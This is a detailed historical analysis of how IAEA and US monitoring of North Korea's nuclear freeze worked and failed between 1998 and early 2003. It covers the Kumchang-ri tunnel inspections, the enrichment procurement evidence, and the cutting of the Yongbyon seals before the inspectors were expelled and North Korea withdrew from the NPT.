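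North Korea had a real grievance about delay. The Agreed Framework set a target date of 2003 for the reactors, but builders did not pour concrete for the first one until 7 August 2002. The delay also pushed back the start of full inspections, which Albright estimated in 2000 would begin in about 2004.

But the IAEA's own work would also be slow. In September 2000 the agency estimated that it would take three to four years with complete cooperation, and a 2001 study by May and colleagues estimated two to four. The agency would have to reconstruct the reactor's history, measure the plutonium in the spent fuel, analyse the waste, inspect the suspected waste sites and look for undeclared equipment. It would also have to translate and authenticate years of documents and follow up any leads in them. May and colleagues expected this work to give reasonable confidence about North Korea's past activities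 in general, but only an approximate figure for the plutonium.

In May 2001 the IAEA proposed to begin with two tasks that would take up to a year: checking the Isotope Production Laboratory, near the research reactor, and measuring the plutonium in the canned fuel. Each task addressed one of the two possible sources of the undeclared plutonium, the research reactor's fuel and the 5 MWe reactor's fuel. North Korea declined to start in November, citing delays to the Agreed Framework, but agreed to let inspectors see the laboratory. The IAEA (2002) called this "a visit, not an inspection", and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called it a small but welcome step.

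The visit took place in January 2002. In March, three North Korean officials went to Britain to watch the IAEA calibrate an instrument it intended to use at Yongbyon to measure plutonium in canisters. These steps suggest that North Korea had not ruled out the measurement, but it still did not allow it to begin.

By then the schedule could no longer be met. In April 2002 KEDO gave North Korea a timetable under which the first key components would arrive in mid-2005. Verification would take three to four years, so it would have had to begin between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to finish in time. According to the IAEA's annual report to the General Conference, *Aplicación del Acuerdo de salvaguardias entre el Organismo y la República Popular* (2002), further delay in starting could hold up the reactor project considerably. North Korea was refusing to cooperate until the reactors made progress, and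 that refusal was now likely to delay them.

Throughout 2002 the IAEA tried to arrange another technical meeting that would cover verification of the 1992 declaration. North Korea had not agreed to one by October, when its dispute with the United States over uranium enrichment took precedence over the talks.

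## 1998 to October 2002: suspected nuclear work outside the monitored sites

The freeze covered five named facilities. An intact IAEA seal at the Radiochemical Laboratory showed that nobody had opened the sealed door, but it gave no information about activity in a tunnel 60 kilometres away. In practice, the inspectors could not inspect such a tunnel.

The seals at Yongbyon provided some indirect check on secret reprocessing elsewhere, because a reprocessing plant would have needed spent fuel and the only large known stock was in sealed canisters under cameras. A secret reactor or enrichment plant would have needed only natural uranium, which North Korea mines. The country's 1992 declaration listed two uranium mines and two plants for concentrating the ore, but inspectors do not keep accounts of uranium until it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards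 in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) reports that one building of the Yongbyon fuel plant continued purifying uranium concentrate throughout the freeze. This broke no rule, because neither safeguards nor the freeze applied to that step.

### Powers that could have reached other sites

North Korea's safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, declared or not. However, the IAEA (2013) later acknowledged that it had for years concentrated on what states declared. In the early 1990s, its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed the weakness of that approach.

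The IAEA could also request a special inspection, but North Korea had refused one at the two suspected waste sites in 1993, and the Agreed Framework had postponed that dispute for years.

In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states may add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must report, among other things, its uranium mines and any workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice and take samples. North Korea did not sign one, and it was already refusing much of what its existing agreement required.

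Environmental sampling would have been especially useful for detecting enrichment. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of uranium, which settles on floors and door frames. A laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in a single particle, and a share well above the natural 0.7 per cent shows that the uranium has been enriched. But an inspector has to get close enough to wipe a surface. Albright and Faragasso (2026) write in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* that in September 1992 North Korea let the IAEA visit an explosives test site next to the Yongbyon complex but not take samples. North Korea had reportedly carried out at least 70 test explosions there, and said it used them to shape metal.

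South Korea might have been able to inspect suspected sites itself under the Joint Declaration of 1992, in which the two Koreas promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants and to inspect each other. The talks on these inspections failed, according to *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (McGoldrick, 2003). South Korea wanted challenge inspections anywhere at 24 hours' notice, while North Korea wanted only to check that there were no nuclear weapons on the peninsula. North Korea ended the talks in 1993 over a military exercise. The Agreed Framework committed it to "consistently take steps" to implement the declaration, but the inspections never began.

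Detecting nuclear work outside the monitored sites was left to American intelligence. Larry Niksch of the Congressional Research Service writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2002) that Gallucci and two cabinet secretaries told Congress soon after the Agreed Framework that the United States would end its obligations if North Korea conducted secret nuclear activities. That policy depended on detecting such activities.

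### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported that American satellites had photographed thousands of North Korean workers digging into a mountainside. Quinones's *North Korea's 'New' Nuclear Site* quotes the newspaper as placing the work 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon. The site was in fact north-west of Yongbyon, near the village of Kumchang-ri. Published distances range from 40 to 80 kilometres, but the site's coordinates put it about 60 kilometres from the reactor.

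American officials suspected an underground reactor or reprocessing plant at Kumchangni. According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, South Korean reports mentioned high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard, and an excavation of 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt-class reactor. In October a South Korean opposition politician claimed that installations there and at Taechon would start up in 2002 or 2003 and extract enough plutonium for one weapon within six to 12 months. But a large guarded tunnel with water and electricity could serve many military purposes, and North Korea had many tunnels.

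The report became a political problem within weeks. On 31 August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and some members of the US Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil promised in the Agreed Framework. Congress eventually provided $35 million, on condition that the president certify that North Korea was not doing nuclear work outside the agreement. To keep the freeze going, the Clinton administration now needed access to Kumchang-ri.

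North Korea first said that the underground site at Geumchang-ri was for storing food, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, and later that it had to do with national security. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that North Korea asked for $300 million in return for access. By late February 1999 it wanted a million tons of grain instead, according to Higgins, in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*. The two governments reached an agreement on 16 March, after four rounds of talks. North Korea would grant "satisfactory access" in May and allow further visits, and the United States would start a project, run by American charities, to improve potato growing in North Korea.

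American officials insisted that they would not pay for access and that they gave food aid only on humanitarian grounds. The timing makes that hard to accept in full. Washington announced 100,000 tons of food six days after the agreement and another 400,000 tons on 17 May, the day before its team set out. That brought the year's total to 600,000 tons, which NTI values at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded. But the United States had already given 500,000 tons in 1998, most of it presumably promised before negotiations over the tunnels began, and North Korea was in a famine. If Washington did trade food for the visit, it may have offered the extra 100,000 tons over the 1998 total, or simply an assurance that the aid would continue.

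A team of 14, including technical experts, visited the site from 20 to 22 May, according to the State Department's report, whose text appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). After an introductory tour, they spent two days underground, crossing and recrossing the tunnels on a route they chose in consultation with their hosts. They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex. Above ground, they photographed agreed buildings and saw an electrical substation and dams under construction.

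The inspectors found a large, empty tunnel complex. The digging was almost finished, but nearly all the walls were still bare rock, and they saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. A graphite reactor needs a hall high enough for the core, its shielding and the machines that load fuel from above. From the size and layout of the tunnels, the State Department concluded that the complex was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and not well designed for reprocessing. It found no violation of the Agreed Framework, but added that North Korea could still adapt the site with substantial modifications.

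Sceptics thought that North Korea might have cleared the tunnels before the visit. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*, they pointed to satellite evidence of more vehicles and people at the site beforehand. The nine months between the first press reports and the team's arrival would have been ample time to remove crates or machine tools, but workers could not have removed a reactor's foundations, shielding and pipework and left bare rock. The State Department's spokesman also argued that construction was not far enough along for anyone to bring in nuclear equipment, so there was probably nothing to hide.

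A second team visited in May 2000. The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that the team had unhampered access and found the tunnels unchanged and still empty. Two visits a year apart give some of the assurance that a seal gives, because if North Korea had started fitting out a reactor hall after the first visit, the second team would probably have seen the work.

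Nobody has explained publicly what the tunnels were for. Albright and Faragasso have since identified a probable test site for high explosives one kilometre away. It was there by 2010 and has craters 5 to 8 metres wide. Another group interpreted the same place as a missile launch site. If Albright and Faragasso are right, North Korea developed weapons in this valley at some point. However, tests of this kind need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and the finding does not contradict what the American teams saw.

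The United States negotiated its way into Kumchang-ri, whereas the IAEA had earlier claimed a legal right to enter two waste sites at Yongbyon and failed to get in. The United States could offer food, oil and better relations, and North Korea had an interest in showing visitors a site that contained nothing incriminating. North Korea may have had much more to lose at the waste sites, where the IAEA had laboratory evidence of a false declaration. Its cooperation at Kumchang-ri was therefore a poor guide to what it would do if American suspicions were correct.

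The method was also slow and covered only one site at a time. The North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to the Speaker, U.S. House of Representatives* (1999), written by nine Republican members of Congress, cites an estimate of 8,000 underground structures in the country. American analysts had picked out Kumchang-ri because it was enormous and the digging was visible from space. An enrichment plant would be harder to spot because it could fit into an ordinary factory building.

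### Centrifuges and the evidence of purchases

To enrich uranium in centrifuges, a plant first turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF₆). Each centrifuge is a cylinder that spins at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift outwards and the gas near the centre becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds in a cascade, where each stage feeds the next.

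Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste takes

SWU = *P* V(*x*ₚ) + *W* V(*x*_w) − *F* V(*x*_f), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. For uranium enriched to 90 per cent, with 0.3 per cent left in the waste, one kilogram of product takes about 193 SWU and 218 kilograms of natural uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is about 28 kilograms of this product. It would need roughly 6 tons of natural uranium, an eighth of one core for the 5 MWe reactor.

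North Korea could have taken 6 tons of uranium from its mines without touching the fuel rods that inspectors were counting or breaking any seals at Yongbyon. American satellites had little to look for either. A reactor like Yongbyon's gives off 25 megawatts of heat, whereas a centrifuge plant producing 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year would draw about 90 kilowatts, even at a high estimate of 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU. McGoldrick, a former State Department official, wrote that such a plant had no obvious signatures and was not difficult to conceal.

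The evidence therefore came mostly from what North Korea bought or tried to buy. According to McGoldrick's survey of official statements and press reports, North Korea tried to buy frequency converters from Japan in 1999. These devices supply the high-frequency current that drives centrifuge motors. In 2000 the United States apparently learned of attempts to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium, and equipment for feeding UF₆ into a cascade and drawing it off. Many of these goods have ordinary industrial uses, but the combination is hard to explain without centrifuges.

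Sigal, in *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002*, cites reports in Der Spiegel that a North Korean named Yun Ho-jin approached a small German export firm that spring to order 214 aluminium tubes. Yun, who had been a North Korean envoy to the IAEA for 14 years, said he was acting for a Chinese aircraft manufacturer.

North Korea probably got its enrichment know-how from Pakistan, which had used centrifuges to enrich uranium for its own weapons. Niksch writes that North Korea supplied Pakistan with missiles in the late 1990s and that Pakistan reportedly helped North Korea with enrichment. The congressional advisory group was already worried about such a trade in 1999, when it wrote of "significant evidence" that North Korea was trying to acquire enrichment technology. McGoldrick cites a trade journal's report that Pakistan may have provided a complete design for a proven centrifuge, prototype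 parts and help with manufacturing. He thought it unlikely that Pakistan had sent large numbers of finished centrifuges.

In the autumn of 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more weapons a year by the middle of the decade. The published figures behind this estimate are hard to reconcile. McGoldrick mentions a plant of some 2,000 centrifuges, each providing about one SWU a year. Such a plant would produce only 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, less than half a significant quantity. North Korea would have needed several times as many machines, or much better ones, to make two weapons a year. According to the trade journal, the CIA had also assumed that North Korea had received unprecedented foreign help.

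Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defence for policy, said that there was much about the programme that American officials did not know. They had a list of suspected sites, including the Academy of Sciences near Pyongyang, but had not confirmed a location. According to a book that Sigal cites, Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had told senators in March 2002 that the administration had no evidence of cheating, though it lacked confidence that North Korea would keep complying. History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006) says that the evidence accumulated over the following summer.

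### The Kelly meeting

James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, led an American delegation to Pyongyang from 3 to 5 October 2002 and told North Korean officials that the United States knew about an enrichment programme. On 16 October Washington announced that the officials had admitted to the programme.

Niksch's account, written the following month, follows the American version. Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework for North Korea, acknowledged the programme, said his country also had "more powerful" weapons, and called for a new agreement. North Korea wanted a non-aggression pact and an end to what it saw as American obstruction of its economy.

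North Korea soon disputed this. Its foreign ministry said on 25 October that it had told Kelly it was *entitled* to possess nuclear weapons, and more powerful weapons, to defend itself. Whether the statement was an admission or only a claim to a right may have depended on its exact wording and translation, and neither government has published a full transcript. *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*, Hecker's testimony to the US Senate, reports that the vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, denied during Hecker's visit in January 2004 that North Korea had any programme to make highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* says instead that North Korea first denied having made the admission, then conceded that it had a programme when American officials confronted it with new evidence.

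The Americans who heard Kang took his words as an admission. He may have meant to be ambiguous, since a vague threat would have helped a government seeking a new bargain. Either way, his words add little to the technical evidence. Even by the American account, he did not say where the plant was, how many machines it had or whether it had enriched anything.

### Cheating, shopping or hedging

Many in the Bush administration concluded that North Korea had never meant to give up nuclear weapons and had moved to a route that the inspectors were not watching. John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for" to break the Agreed Framework. Niksch dates the start of the programme to after 1995. McGoldrick found signs of interest going back to the late 1980s, but thought serious efforts began in the late 1990s. The evidence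 of cheating is therefore stronger for the last years of the freeze than for its beginning.

Others doubted that North Korea had got beyond buying equipment. McGoldrick thought it had gone further, concluding in January 2003 that it was probably making and testing centrifuges and building a plant, but had not produced significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. Bolton himself said only that North Korea was "seeking" the capability to produce it on a large scale. American intelligence later moved some way towards the doubters' view. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior intelligence official for North Korea, told the Senate that analysts had high confidence that North Korea had made the purchases, but only medium confidence that a production programme still existed.

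Whether the enrichment work violated North Korea's agreements depends on how far it had gone. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment. The Joint Declaration banned enrichment *facilities*. The safeguards agreement required North Korea to give the IAEA design information on a new plant before nuclear material entered it, and to report uranium once it was pure enough to enrich. Buying tubes and spinning empty centrifuges would have gone against the purpose of all three agreements without clearly breaking the terms of any. An operating plant would have violated the Joint Declaration and, if undeclared, the safeguards agreement.

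Another possibility is that North Korea was hedging against the failure of the Agreed Framework. By 1998 the oil was late, the reactors were years behind schedule, American sanctions remained, and North Korea was openly threatening to reopen Yongbyon. The purchases that McGoldrick describes began soon afterwards. Hedging fits the timing better than a reaction to George W. Bush, whose "axis of evil" speech came in January 2002, after the known attempts to buy converters and aluminium. But a government that had always intended to cheat would have bought much the same equipment, and the evidence does not show whether North Korea would have given up the programme if the reactors had arrived on time.

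### What later evidence settled

The most important later finding about the freeze years came from Libya, which gave up its secret nuclear programme in 2003. In 2001 the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad, had shipped Libya a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride (UF₆). *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (Albright and Brannan, 2011) notes that the IAEA judged the uranium "very likely" to have come from North Korea. The agency inferred that North Korea had an undeclared capability to convert uranium to UF₆ before 2001.

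Plants usually make UF₆ from UF₄. North Korea had stopped making UF₄ at Yongbyon in 1992, and the freeze covered the building. In 2002 inspectors found it too corroded to run without extensive refurbishment. So unless North Korea was using up UF₄ from before the freeze, it must have had another conversion line elsewhere. If the IAEA's attribution is right, North Korea had moved beyond procurement by 2001 and was processing undeclared nuclear material while inspectors were living at Yongbyon, though this does not show that it had enriched any.

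In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker and other American visitors a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Their hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, and was making low-enriched uranium for a reactor. The IAEA has not been able to inspect the hall but has observed signs consistent with operation since early 2012. Six cascades of equal size would have about 333 machines each, close to the 344 in a design Khan had supplied to his customers. If North Korea rearranged the cascades, the hall could produce about 41 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year at 8,000 SWU, roughly the output the CIA had predicted for the mid-2000s.

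The hall was in a building at the fuel fabrication plant, which the IAEA had monitored until 2002 and again from 2007. Its inspectors left for good in April 2009, the month the visitors' hosts said construction of the hall began. A country that installs 2,000 working centrifuges in about 19 months has almost certainly learned to make and test them elsewhere first. The hall is therefore strong evidence of an earlier programme at another site, but it does not show whether that site had a production plant, a pilot cascade or only a workshop in 2002.

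Where this earlier work took place is still disputed. The IAEA has studied a complex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which North Korea built before the Yongbyon hall. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kusong comes into spotlight* (2026) cites a 2016 report that an aircraft factory in Kusong, the city south of the Kumchang-ri tunnels, might once have held up to 300 centrifuges. When a South Korean minister named Kusong as an enrichment site in March 2026, the United States partly suspended its intelligence sharing with Seoul in protest. North Korea has never answered the letters that the IAEA sent on 17 and 18 October 2002 asking about the reported programme, though a reply could settle much of the dispute.

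## November 2002 to February 2003: how the monitoring ended

The enrichment dispute ended the freeze by halting the fuel oil deliveries. On 14 November 2002 the board of KEDO, the consortium that delivered the oil and was building the two reactors, suspended deliveries from the December shipment onwards. KEDO (2002) made future shipments depend on "concrete and credible actions" by North Korea to dismantle its enrichment programme. A last shipment, already on its way, arrived on 19 November. Disarmament Diplomacy's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003) reports that North Korea called the suspension a "wanton violation" of the Agreed Framework. On 22 November North Korea reportedly barred the officials who were to check how it distributed the oil.

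The IAEA was still waiting for an answer to its October letters about enrichment. On 29 November its Board of Governors adopted, without a vote, a resolution demanding a reply, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, again offered senior-level talks. North Korea's foreign minister, Paek Nam Sun, replied that his government could not accept the resolution. He blamed the crisis on American hostility and did not address the enrichment question or the offer of talks.

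### The letters of 12 and 14 December

On 12 December ElBaradei received a letter from Ri Je Son, the head of North Korea's General Department of Atomic Energy. Ri (2002), in *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, announced that North Korea would lift the freeze the next day because it had maintained the freeze on the premise that it would receive 500,000 tons of oil a year, and the deliveries had stopped. He asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from "all of our nuclear facilities" and warned that North Korea would act on its own if the agency did not move quickly.

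ElBaradei told Ri the same day that removing the equipment unilaterally would breach the safeguards agreement. He proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts to arrange a move from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards. His 30 December report to the Board, the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), describes these events.

The proposal did not depend on keeping the facilities shut. A safeguards agreement lets a state run reactors, and even separate plutonium, as long as the IAEA can account for the material. Under the freeze, a seal on a machine showed that the machine was idle. To let North Korea run the reactor, the IAEA would have had to remove some of those seals and watch the loading of the new core instead. But the spent fuel in the pond was subject to safeguards whether or not the reactor was running, so its seals and cameras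 would have had to stay. ElBaradei told Ri on 14 December that the IAEA needed time to work out which equipment it could remove and what it would have to keep or add.

Ri's second letter, also of 14 December, rejected any discussion. He wrote that the freeze was "not pursuant to any agreement or safeguards accord with the IAEA" but only to the Agreed Framework. He said North Korea would therefore unfreeze the facilities on its own, and the inspectors should come to the site and take away their seals and cameras.

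North Korea had held this position since 1994. If the inspectors were at Yongbyon only because of the Agreed Framework, they had no reason to stay once North Korea considered the framework dead. In the IAEA's view, the 1992 safeguards agreement remained fully in force after the freeze ended. If the inspectors had removed all their equipment, as Ri asked, they would have seemed to accept North Korea's reading.

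Ri's argument had two weak points. The IAEA had seals and cameras at Yongbyon before the Agreed Framework, and in 1993 North Korea had agreed to their upkeep to maintain "continuity of safeguards", the phrase ElBaradei used in his replies. Ri had also asked the IAEA to remove equipment from all nuclear facilities, which would include the research reactor and the fuel rod store. These had never been part of the freeze, so its end was no reason to stop monitoring them.

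The IAEA sent its list of the equipment that had to stay in place only on 21 December, the day North Korea began cutting the seals. An earlier list might have given North Korea something concrete to answer, but it probably would not have changed the outcome, because North Korea ignored the list when it cut the seals at the pond, the fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant over the next three days.

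### Four days at Yongbyon

On 21 December the inspectors told ElBaradei that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the 5 MWe reactor and interfered with the cameras. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* dates the first cutting to 22 December, but the Board report and an IAEA press release (2002) give the 21st.

North Korea also removed the safeguards equipment from the dry store near the reactor, which held 20 damaged spent fuel rods. These may account for some of the 76 rods missing from the final canning count. If they held as much plutonium as the average rod in the core unloaded in 1994, they contained only about 65 grams in total, but if they were discharged before 1994, they were also evidence about the reactor's past. ElBaradei asked North Korea to let inspectors reseal the store immediately and not to run the reactor until the necessary safeguards equipment was in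 place.

On 22 December North Korea cut all the seals and disabled all the cameras at the spent fuel pond. This was the most serious step, because the fuel canisters in the pond held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The next day it cut seals on equipment and large quantities of scrap containing uranium at the fuel fabrication plant. On 23 and 24 December it cut seals and disabled the cameras at the Radiochemical Laboratory, the reprocessing plant.

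The seals at the laboratory had covered a small amount of plutonium oxide powder, presumably the plutonium that North Korea declared in 1992, and smaller amounts of plutonium in the waste tanks. Neither was enough for a bomb, but the mismatch between the powder and the waste was part of the IAEA's evidence that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. North Korea could now alter both materials.

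There was little to dismantle at the two unfinished reactors, which inspectors had monitored mainly by comparing photographs.

| Date | Event | Days since the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Ri asks the IAEA to remove its equipment | 0 |
| 21 December | First seals cut, at the 5 MWe reactor | 9 |
| 22 December | Spent fuel pond | 10 |
| 23 December | Fabrication plant; work starts at the reprocessing plant | 11 |
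| 24 December | Last seals removed, at the reprocessing plant | 12 |
| 27 December | North Korea orders the inspectors out | 15 |
| 31 December | Last two inspectors leave the country | 19 |

North Korea said it was restarting the facilities to generate electricity. This is hard to believe for the near term. Heavy fuel oil releases about 40 gigajoules of heat per ton, so power stations that burned 500,000 tons a year and turned a third of the heat into electricity would produce about 210 megawatts on average. The 5 MWe reactor could replace about a fortieth of that at its planned output, and about a hundredth at the 2.2 megawatts that visitors saw in 2004. The two larger reactors could have replaced all of it, but they were unfinished.

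North Korea's electricity argument was weakest for the reprocessing plant. Ri wrote on 27 December that North Korea would prepare the plant to deal safely with the spent fuel from its power reactors. Such fuel corrodes, which is a reason to reprocess it, but a new core would not have been due for reprocessing for about three years. In an IAEA press release (2002), ElBaradei called the plant "irrelevant" to North Korea's ability to produce electricity and described the moves towards restarting it as "nuclear brinkmanship".

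Opening the plant and the pond made more sense as a step towards weapons or as pressure on the United States. The foreign ministry said on 12 December that refreezing the facilities depended entirely on the American attitude, which sounds like an invitation to bargain. In *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, published in April 2003, du Preez and Potter thought either explanation was possible. North Korea may also have wanted to avoid scrutiny of its past nuclear work, because ordinary safeguards would have required it to let the IAEA verify its 1992 declaration without the delay that the Agreed Framework had allowed.

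### What the inspectors saw and took home

The inspectors watched much of this happen. Yousry Abushady, their contact in Vienna, recalled in the IAEA's January 2003 account that North Korean officials covered all the cameras and turned them to face the wall. About a hundred officials and staff looked on as the equipment came down. The inspectors recovered every metal seal that North Korea had cut, along with the tapes and video cards from all 15 cameras.

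North Korea could have kept or destroyed these recordings, but Ri had asked the inspectors to collect their equipment. North Korea had announced its plans, and the recordings could add little to what the inspectors had already reported, but they could still provide evidence about the period before the cutting.

Staff in Vienna could still use the marks inside each returned cap to confirm that nobody had replaced the seal with a copy. The wires were less useful, because North Korea had cut them before an inspector could examine them in place. If someone had secretly cut a wire earlier, repaired it and then cut it again at the same point, the returned pieces might not have shown this. But inspectors had checked the seals frequently, and the recordings should also have shown anyone working on the racks in the pond.

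If the seals and recordings were in order, the IAEA could show that the canisters were still in the pond when its cameras there stopped on 22 December. The seals at the reprocessing plant came off only after that, so the agency could also be highly confident that the canned fuel had not gone through the plant. The IAEA's January account does not give the results of the examination. ElBaradei's report to the Board attributed the loss of assurance to North Korea's actions in December and mentioned no sign that it had opened anything earlier.

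That evidence started to go out of date as soon as the seals were cut. ElBaradei told the Board that to restore continuity of knowledge, the IAEA would have to put its equipment back at the reactor, the pond and the reprocessing plant, and measure the nuclear material. The agency had no plutonium measurement from when the spent fuel was canned to compare with a new one.

The IAEA could no longer verify that North Korea was not diverting nuclear material, including the spent fuel the agency had been watching since 1994. The agency had been unable since 1993 to check whether North Korea had declared everything, and it expected that doing so would now be extremely difficult.

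The inspectors could still report on activity at Yongbyon for a few days after the equipment had gone. On 26 December, the IAEA reported that North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor (PBS NewsHour, 2002). By the next day, it had moved about 2,000 of the roughly 8,000 needed to start the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002). The IAEA had refused to allow this same transfer in June 1998. At 1,000 rods a day, North Korea would have finished moving the rods around 2 January, two days after the last inspectors left the country.

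On 26 December the IAEA asked to put its seals and cameras back, and got no reply. The next day Ri wrote that the inspectors' mission had "automatically come to its end" with the freeze and that they should leave. ElBaradei answered that the safeguards agreement still required them to be there, particularly while North Korea loaded the reactor or ran the reprocessing plant. On 28 December North Korean officials told the inspectors that they had received his letter and would not respond.

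The two remaining inspectors reached Pyongyang on Sunday 29 December, according to VOA's *IAEA Inspectors Due to Leave North Korea* (2002), so nobody from the IAEA was at Yongbyon in the two days before they flew to Beijing on the 31st. UN News' *IAEA inspectors leave DPR of Korea* reports that the agency kept an office in the country and stored its equipment there after making an inventory. According to the IAEA's *News Update on North Korea, 30 December 2002* (2002), ElBaradei had already told CNN that "we are completely out".

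### Nine days' warning

The IAEA's goal was to detect any diversion of spent fuel within three months, and ElBaradei learned of the first cut seals on the day they were cut. The inspectors on site were as important to this as the equipment, because the recordings had to be collected by hand. North Korea had also told him nine days earlier what it intended to do.

Because of the seals and cameras, North Korea had to break the monitoring openly to get at the plutonium. It did so while the plutonium was still in the spent fuel, which gave governments some time to respond. On 27 December North Korea told the IAEA that it would restart the reprocessing plant within a month or two. At its nominal rate, the plant would then have taken about five weeks to extract the first 8 kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity. North Korea would have had that amount between early March and early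 April 2003.

The IAEA could not make North Korea stop. It could not offer fuel oil, sanctions relief or the non-aggression pact that North Korea wanted from Washington. The White House said on 12 December that it would not enter into dialogue in response to threats or broken commitments, while North Korea refused to discuss the freeze with anyone except the United States. The IAEA and North Korea exchanged letters during the nine days but could not settle the dispute.

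Kenneth Brill, the American representative, told the Board on 6 January that North Korea was the first country to disable the IAEA's containment and surveillance systems unilaterally (Acronym Institute, *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, January 6*, 2003). That may well be true of whole systems, but inspectors had found individual seals broken at the Radiochemical Laboratory in 1994.

### The Board and the withdrawal from the treaty

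At that meeting the Board gave North Korea another chance. ElBaradei had recommended that the Board "demand" compliance, but it repeated its earlier calls and added that it wanted a peaceful solution. It also deplored the removal of the equipment "in the strongest terms" and asked North Korea to readmit the inspectors, allow the equipment back and meet IAEA officials immediately. If North Korea did not take the necessary steps, the Board would consider it in further non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Two days later, ElBaradei said he expected an answer within weeks at most.

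North Korea answered on 10 January by announcing that it would leave the NPT the next day. In its statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), it said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. If Washington ended its "hostile policy", it offered to prove this through separate verification with the United States, which would have left the IAEA out.

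The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea argued that it had already completed all but one day of that period in 1993, before it suspended its first withdrawal.

ElBaradei argued against this in his January report to the Board. The Russian text, the IAEA's *Доклад Генерального директора об осуществлении резолюции, принятой Советом 6 января 2003 года* (2003), acknowledges that only the treaty's members can interpret it. But the IAEA had to take a view, because the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as North Korea belongs to the treaty. The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides only for revoking one. ElBaradei concluded that the 1993 suspension should count as a revocation, and that North Korea had to give a new notice of the full three months.

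North Korea could cite its June 1993 joint statement with the United States, which said the suspension would last as long as North Korea considered necessary. But the United States could not waive the notice period on behalf of the other members. North Korea's reading would also defeat the purpose of the period, because any state could use up all but one day of its notice and then keep the right to leave with one day's notice indefinitely.

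The withdrawal statement also undermined Ri's December letters. North Korea declared that withdrawing from the treaty made it "totally free from the binding force" of the safeguards agreement. If it had to leave the treaty to escape the agreement, the agreement still bound it when it cut the seals in December. North Korea would have had little reason to declare itself free of the agreement if, as it might have replied, its "unique status" had suspended the agreement since 1993.

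ElBaradei reported on 23 January that the IAEA still could not verify that no diversion had taken place. The Board put off its next meeting, reportedly at South Korea's request, while Russia and South Korea sent envoys to Pyongyang. On 12 February, the Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and reported the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) gives the vote as 31 to 0, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. Russia called the referral premature and said it would have supported the resolution if the United States and North Korea had opened direct talks.

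### The Security Council's response

The Security Council first passed the matter to experts because it was important and very complicated, the German ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, explained in UN News' *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*. The Council itself did not take it up until 9 April, 56 days after the referral and 109 days after North Korea cut the first seal. In 1993, the Council took 40 days from the Board's referral to pass a resolution calling on North Korea to comply.

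The Council did not adopt a resolution this time. Its president, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser of Mexico, told reporters after a closed meeting that members had expressed concern and would keep following developments. According to RFE/RL (2003), American officials had wanted a statement condemning North Korea, but China and Russia thought it would escalate the crisis and pressed for talks between North Korea and the United States.

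du Preez and Potter gave further reasons for the weak response. The Council was divided over the war in Iraq, which had begun in March. Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and had reportedly cooperated with North Korea on missiles and enrichment, held a seat. North Korea had also said that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The United States, they noted, had helped put the issue on the agenda but had not pressed the Council to act.

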